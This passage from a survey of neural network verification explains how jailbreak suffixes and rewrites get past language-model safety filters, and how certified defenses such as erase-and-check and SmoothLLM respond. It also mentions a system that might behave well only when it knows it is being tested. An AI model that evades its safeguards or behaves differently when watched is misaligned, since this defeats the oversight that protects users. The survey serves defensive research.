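Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. The certificates it issued for the distilled CIFAR-10 student in an earlier section are therefore proofs about an idealised network, not the one that runs on a graphics processor. Jia and Rinard suggest a different remedy in which weights and neuron values are restricted to a coarse grid. If the grid is coarse enough, rounding to the nearest grid point removes all numerical error, and the network computes exactly what the verifier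 analysed. They add that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

### Errors in the verifier

A sound method can have a faulty implementation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists five incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, two for CORA and 55 for SobolBox, whose developers don't claim it is sound. NeuralSAT's errors were rare, since it solved 2,437 problems.

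These counts may be too low, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems avoids this because its answers are known in advance. It encodes 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks. Counterexamples can also be disputed. Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated the specification on one machine but not on another because of rounding.

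*SoundnessBench*, the collection of networks with planted errors, exposed faults that the competitions had not. α,β-CROWN returned false proofs for all ten planted errors in two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small patches of an image with their averages. The cause was a software library that was correct only for patches without overlaps or gaps, and gave wrong bounds for others without warning. NeuralSAT uses the same library and had the same fault, so agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. The developers have since fixed it.

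The 2023 version of another verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported proofs for 19 of 20 vision transformer test cases with planted errors, and the exact cause is unknown. No verifier gave a false result on the plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks, the types closest to the image classifiers in this field's benchmarks.

Proving a whole verifier correct is rarely practical, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can examine, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy.

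The small example network shows what such a proof can look like. With t = 1, let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the hidden neurons. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so

h1 ≥ x1 + x2 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2.

Adding the ReLU inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2·x1, which is at least 1.4 because x1 is at least 0.7. A counterexample would need a margin of 0 or less, which would require h1 + h2 ≤ 1, so none exists. The verifier only has to report the multipliers, which are 1 for each ReLU inequality and 2 for x1 ≥ 0.7. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction, however long the verifier took to find it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores such multipliers as fractions so the checker can use exact arithmetic.

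Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces that each need their own argument, so proofs can become very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), writing them takes a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some of its optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps from proofs. Its best algorithm shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

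Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID*. Their tool writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker, and the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. The checker also has to be reliable. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the one built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Even a perfect check of a proof about real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

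### New inputs and chosen inputs

Certified accuracy estimates the share of new images from the same source that a verifier could certify. If the n test images are independent draws from that source, and nobody used them to choose the network, a measured share p has a 95% margin of error of about

2·√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the distilled CIFAR-10 student, with p = 65.08% and n = 10,000, the sampling error is about one percentage point. Experiments with randomized smoothing often use only 1,000 images, so a certified accuracy of 37% could be off by three points. The formula doesn't cover the bias from tuning on the test images, which can be larger than the sampling error.

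For a single new image, running the verifier is more useful than the average, but a proof shows only that the answer is stable, and the answer can still be wrong. In Murray's results, if rounding is ignored, the CIFAR-10 network's answer was certifiably stable on 46.12% of the test images, and both stable and correct on 35.95%. About 22% of the certified answers were therefore wrong, compared with 42% of all answers. On MNIST, fewer than 1% of the certified answers were wrong.

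If images come from a different source, such as another type of camera, each proof remains valid, but the 65% certified accuracy no longer applies. The verifier might certify none of the new images. If one image in five comes from the new source, the old result supports a certified accuracy of only 0.8 · 65%, or 52%, for the mixture.

Certified accuracy also assumes that the starting image is chosen at random. An adversary who selects it needs only one weak image, as in the test set attack described earlier. Known attacks cause the distilled student to err on 31.61% of the test images, so someone who draws five images from the same source and attacks each one has about an 85% chance of at least one success.

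A system could refuse to act on any input without a proof that the network's classification is stable. This stops attacks that move an input slightly across a decision boundary, but an adversary can still submit an image whose classification is wrong but provably stable.

Specifications for whole regions avoid this problem because they hold wherever in the region the adversary starts. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark called cersyve, in which the verifier must prove safety properties for every state in a bounded space. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. They note that most other benchmarks cover only small sets around data points or part of the state space. Image classifiers have no comparable solution, because nobody can define the region that contains, for example, all pictures of cats.

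### When the right answer changes

If the perturbation set contains an image that people would label differently, a network certified to keep its label must get that image wrong.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a digit of another class that looked similar after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original by at most 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, within the same limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

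One published network had a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof behind the 87% was correct, but certified accuracy counts the original label as right even when people would label the altered image differently.

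Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, and rarely include ambiguous shapes between two digits. A network can therefore be insensitive to differences that matter to people without losing accuracy on the test set.

One reply is to choose a smaller radius. A change of 0.4 per pixel is very large, and at 0.3 the program changed the accepted label of only 21% of its images. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work where changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The usual CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are smaller, so this evidence doesn't show that certificates at those radii require wrong answers.

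A smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove the mismatch between distance and meaning. Replacing a small object in a photograph can change the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding invisible noise to the whole picture. A radius large enough to cover the noise then also covers the replacement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every new image, because each image would be closest to the example of its own class.

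Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still agreed less often than a network with no defence.

### What a certificate should state

To be usable, a certificate has to state:

- the property, including whether it requires the correct label or only an unchanged one,
- the input set, with its distance and radius, and for a certified accuracy also the source and number of the test inputs and whether they influenced the choice of network,
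- the arithmetic, meaning either exact numbers or a particular format, and the implementations to which the proof applies, as Jia and Rinard recommend,
- the verifier, with its version and time limit, and whether an independent checker confirmed the proof,
- the confidence level, if any step is statistical, as in randomized smoothing or in the method that one VNN-COMP tool, NNV, uses for large networks.

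For the distilled student and one correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, the first three entries would be that the label stays correct, that this holds for every change of up to 2/255 per pixel, and that it holds in exact arithmetic. If the faster verifiers had failed, the fourth would be α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last entry would be empty because the proof involves no sampling.

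## Language models and AI alignment

The first two entries of such a certificate, the property and the input set, are already hard to specify for a chatbot. Developers would like to prove that a model never gives harmful help, but no formula defines harmful help, and the input set would have to contain every way of asking for it.

### What changes for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token replies to a single request. The inputs are also discrete, which already loosened the bounds for word substitutions.

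Attention layers, the main components of these models, are also hard to bound, and large models have dozens of them. Each layer computes weighted averages of information from different positions in the text, with weights that also depend on the text. Suppose two weights always sum to 1, each can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and both multiply the value 5. The output is always 5, but interval bounds give 2 to 8 because they treat the weights as independent.

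Most certificates for language models concern jailbreaks, which are prompts altered so that a model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A small perturbation set makes little sense against such attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the attacker has no need to hide the change from human readers, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

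Researchers have therefore mostly treated the language model as a black box and tried to prove something about a procedure built around it.

### Erase-and-check

The procedure that Kumar and colleagues proposed relies on a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Continue until d tokens are gone.
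3. Reject the prompt if the filter labelled any of these versions harmful.

If the filter flags a request and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt. This holds for any filter and any appended text of up to d tokens, including text from future attacks.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so the result means little without the figures for safe prompts, which now have to pass the filter up to d + 1 times. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. These figures are measured and carry no guarantee. To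 improve them, Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, so that it would recognise the fragments as safe.

The computation grows steeply if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because the procedure must then try erasing every set of up to d tokens. For a 50-token prompt and d = 20, it must check more than 100 trillion versions instead of 21.

The guarantee also covers only the filter's classification of requests it already recognises as harmful. If someone rewords a harmful request, erasing tokens doesn't recover the original, so the proof doesn't apply.

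### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, to language models. Gaussian noise is unsuitable for text, so their defence changes characters:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Let the model reply to every copy, and let a judge decide whether each reply is harmful.
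3. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority verdict.

The language model needs no retraining. If α is the probability that a single copy gets a harmless reply, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)^(N − t), summed over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives 99.4%, but α = 0.4 gives only 37%.

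This formula is ordinary probability theory, so the strength of the certificate depends on what is known about α. Robey and colleagues consider attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. They assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, they can calculate α exactly as the probability that the random replacements change at least k characters of the suffix.

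For images, the smoothing certificate follows from the observed votes for any classifier. SmoothLLM's certificate instead assumes that the attack is fragile, which is most of what a user would want to establish. The assumption can't be strictly true if two successful suffixes of the same length differ in k or more characters, since changing one into the other would leave the attack working. Kumar and colleagues describe the supply of such suffixes as endless. The definition also keeps the request fixed, while the defence scrambles characters in the request too, so the formula is correct only if those changes make no difference.

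The measured results are better than the certificate. GCG, an automated search for suffixes, succeeded on 98% of requests against the model Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. When the defence replaced characters in more than six copies of the prompt, both rates fell below 1%. An attack designed to defeat the defence did no better. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request in natural language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also made the models less useful. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies.

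The method depends entirely on the judge, which the theory treats as a given yes-or-no function. Robey and colleagues found that heavily scrambled prompts sometimes led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several common judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

### A probabilistic version

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters of the suffix changed, the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with random replacement, their fitted curve is 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%.

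They therefore weaken the assumption. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if the attack works with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Then α is at least (1 − ε) times the probability that the defence changes at least k characters of the suffix.

The bound follows from the new assumption, but the data do not establish the assumption for each suffix. In their worked example, they set ε to 0.05 as the acceptable risk, then choose k = 6 because the fitted curve drops below 5% there. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters replaced, α is then at least about 0.93, and a vote over ten copies should fail about twice in 100,000 attempts. But the 5% is an average over many suffixes. That average could arise if one suffix in 20 always worked, however its characters changed, and the others never did. The vote would then fail on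 5% of the attacks, and extra copies would not help.

An attacker would look for those sturdy suffixes, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes. They also acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or larger models, so their result is best read as a prediction for attacks like the ones they measured.

### Training a model on prompts with hidden tokens

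The 2026 method closest to verified training changes the language model itself. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens in copies of the user's prompt, have the model decide whether to refuse each copy, and take a vote. An ordinary model does badly when much of the prompt is missing, so they fine-tune Llama-3-8B on such prompts, varying the share of hidden tokens between examples. This serves the same purpose as training an image classifier on noisy pictures.

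The certificate needs no assumption about fragile attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens, and let ρ be the probability that a random copy hides all of them. Those copies are the same as for the original prompt, so the model's decisions on them don't change. On the remaining copies, a share of 1 − ρ, every refusal could become compliance. The share of refusals can thus fall by 1 − ρ while the share of compliance rises by as much. Refusal is certain to keep its majority if its original lead is more than

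2(1 − ρ).

The proof in the paper ends with this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by exactly 1. In the recommended setting, the model receives 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token is hidden in 30% of the copies and ρ is 0.3. The proof's condition would require a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1, while the theorem requires only 0.4.

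The theorem is false. One counterexample is a model that refuses unless its input contains a particular token. It always refuses on the original prompt, so the lead is 1. If the attacker puts in that token, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips.

The proof therefore certifies no replaced tokens in the recommended setting, where the paper reports an average of 14.6. That average is too high even under the paper's own condition, which allows at most seven replaced tokens when all 100,000 copies agree. If the model is given only 10% of the tokens, the correct condition can certify up to six replaced tokens. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, then falls from 67.9% in the recommended setting to 34.2%.

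The measured robustness does not depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning and voting together reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%. This would be a good result, but the figures need independent confirmation because the text misstates figures from the tables in several places. For example, it gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, while the table has 62.1%.

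### Conversations

A guarantee for one reply weakens over a conversation. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever the attacker does, ten replies in a row are safe with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

One paper defines "safety persistence" to mean that, with probability at least β, a conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. The paper claims that when β is larger than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn, βᵏ is a better bound over k turns than pᵏ. But by the paper's own definitions, β can't be larger than p, because staying safe and keeping a distance is never more likely than staying safe.

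A second bound, based on sorting conversations into clusters, does not have this flaw, but its inputs are estimates from sampling. Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits to reference messages. It does not cover the conversational attacks that work best against current models, because those change the meaning of the messages.

### Verification as a route to alignment

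AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average behaviour would not be enough for powerful systems, because a single rare failure could cause irreversible damage. He was more concerned about "malign" failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, than about incompetence. He suggested verification as one remedy, alongside adversarial training and transparency (examining a model's internal computations).

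Adversarial training, he noted, does not fix failures that the adversary misses. Verification could cover those too, but complexity and specification make it difficult. He thought the complexity might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and check only an "easy" property that it satisfies by a wide margin. Verified training is based on this idea, and the certified image classifiers support it to some extent, despite their lower accuracy.

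Specification looked like a worse problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that it seemed to be a deal-breaker unless verification was combined with other methods, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want from an AI system.

Christiano proposed a way to avoid writing a specification. An overseer, perhaps a person helped by several AI systems, would judge whether an output is catastrophically bad. A slow but trusted model of that overseer could then serve as the specification for a faster system, since developers need the slow model only during verification. Shah accepted that this might work in theory but expected it to require very large resources. Verification methods usually rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, and the overseer's judgements would have to cover every possible input. This might still be manageable if avoiding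 catastrophically bad outputs is much easier than doing the task itself, and Shah agreed that his objection need not hold in every case.

The proposal changes the property from "does what people want" to something like "never takes a clearly unacceptable action". This property can be inexact and forbid some harmless actions too, as long as enough useful ones remain, much as the robot in the first section could follow a stricter rule than necessary. The proposal leaves usefulness to ordinary training.

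If a learned judge decides what is unacceptable, a proof shows only that the model's outputs would pass the judge, which can be wrong. If a program can check the property on each output, as with "never delete a file without permission", a check at run time is simpler than verified training. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents that plan and act through language models, finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach in its field with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

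The survey also supports Shah's objection. When language models translate instructions into formal specifications, the results usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. Proving that a network meets such a specification gives false assurance.

### The injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well adversarial training alone could enforce a narrow property. A language model added one sentence to each short story, and the system was not allowed to introduce an injury to anyone in the story. A classifier read each proposed sentence and rejected it if an injury seemed too likely. People then searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some using a tool that suggested wording changes, and Redwood trained the classifier on what they found.

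Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, report that adversarial training tripled the time people needed to find a failure on their own and doubled it, from 13 to 26 minutes, when they had a tool to help. Later classifiers also resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, so training did more than replace old failures with new ones.

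On ordinary stories, the classifier was already very reliable before adversarial training, when about 0.003% of the sentences it accepted contained an injury. Afterwards the rate was about 0.002%, a difference well within the uncertainty. At the 0.003% rate, finding one failure by random sampling would mean reading about 30,000 sentences and would cost roughly $10,000, while a person with the tool found one for about $8.

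The result is partly encouraging for narrow properties, because a large safety margin barely reduced the quality of the text. The classifier rejected more than half of all proposed sentences, yet raters preferred the unfiltered ones only about 51% of the time (50% would mean no difference). But a person could still find a failure in under half an hour, and the method did not indicate how many remained. Redwood later described its first announcement of these results as too positive.

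Verified training could not simply have replaced the search, because "injury" had no definition apart from human judgement and no one had described the set of all stories in a form a verifier could use. The classifier was also small by today's standards, with about 300 million parameters, and larger models may learn more from each example.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend guarantees from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. A "guaranteed safe" system has these components:

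- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable,
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The drone controller trained with CT-BaB is a small example in which the equations of motion are the world model, falling energy is the specification, and α,β-CROWN is the verifier. The method still needs much more development, since this controller had only eight inputs and its world model left out wind.

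Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that later conditions will resemble the test conditions. A car may drive a million miles without an accident, but that record loses its value if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A proof over all inputs avoids this problem because it covers the inputs on which the system would behave differently.

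Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI to bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is better evidence for the value of theory than for the need for formal proof, since engineers achieved it with approximate models and safety margins. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows, instead of a proof, a bound on the probability of harm or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

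The specification objection applies here too. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. This protects against a mistake in one specification but not against an omission they all share.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, cautions that formal guarantees are only as good as the world model in which they hold. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and require the world model to cover every relevant effect, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen. Relaxations in neural network verification use the same approach and have the same drawback. If the model allows for too much, the guarantee is sound, but the verifier can no longer prove that any useful action is safe.

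*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its priorities as "guaranteed safety by design", but notes that formal world models remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience and build simplified versions that a verifier can analyse, with the error between the two measured. This is still a research proposal, though it cites early results for each part. None of the methods for language-model agents reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* is at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning without making the agent less useful.

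The Singapore document also lists a route that avoids verifying large networks. Developers would extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and prove the program correct. Language models may make this more practical. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) studies how they can write proofs about code, and describes this kind of verification as still rare in production systems. But the route works only for knowledge that can be written as a program. The document gives the example of a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother.
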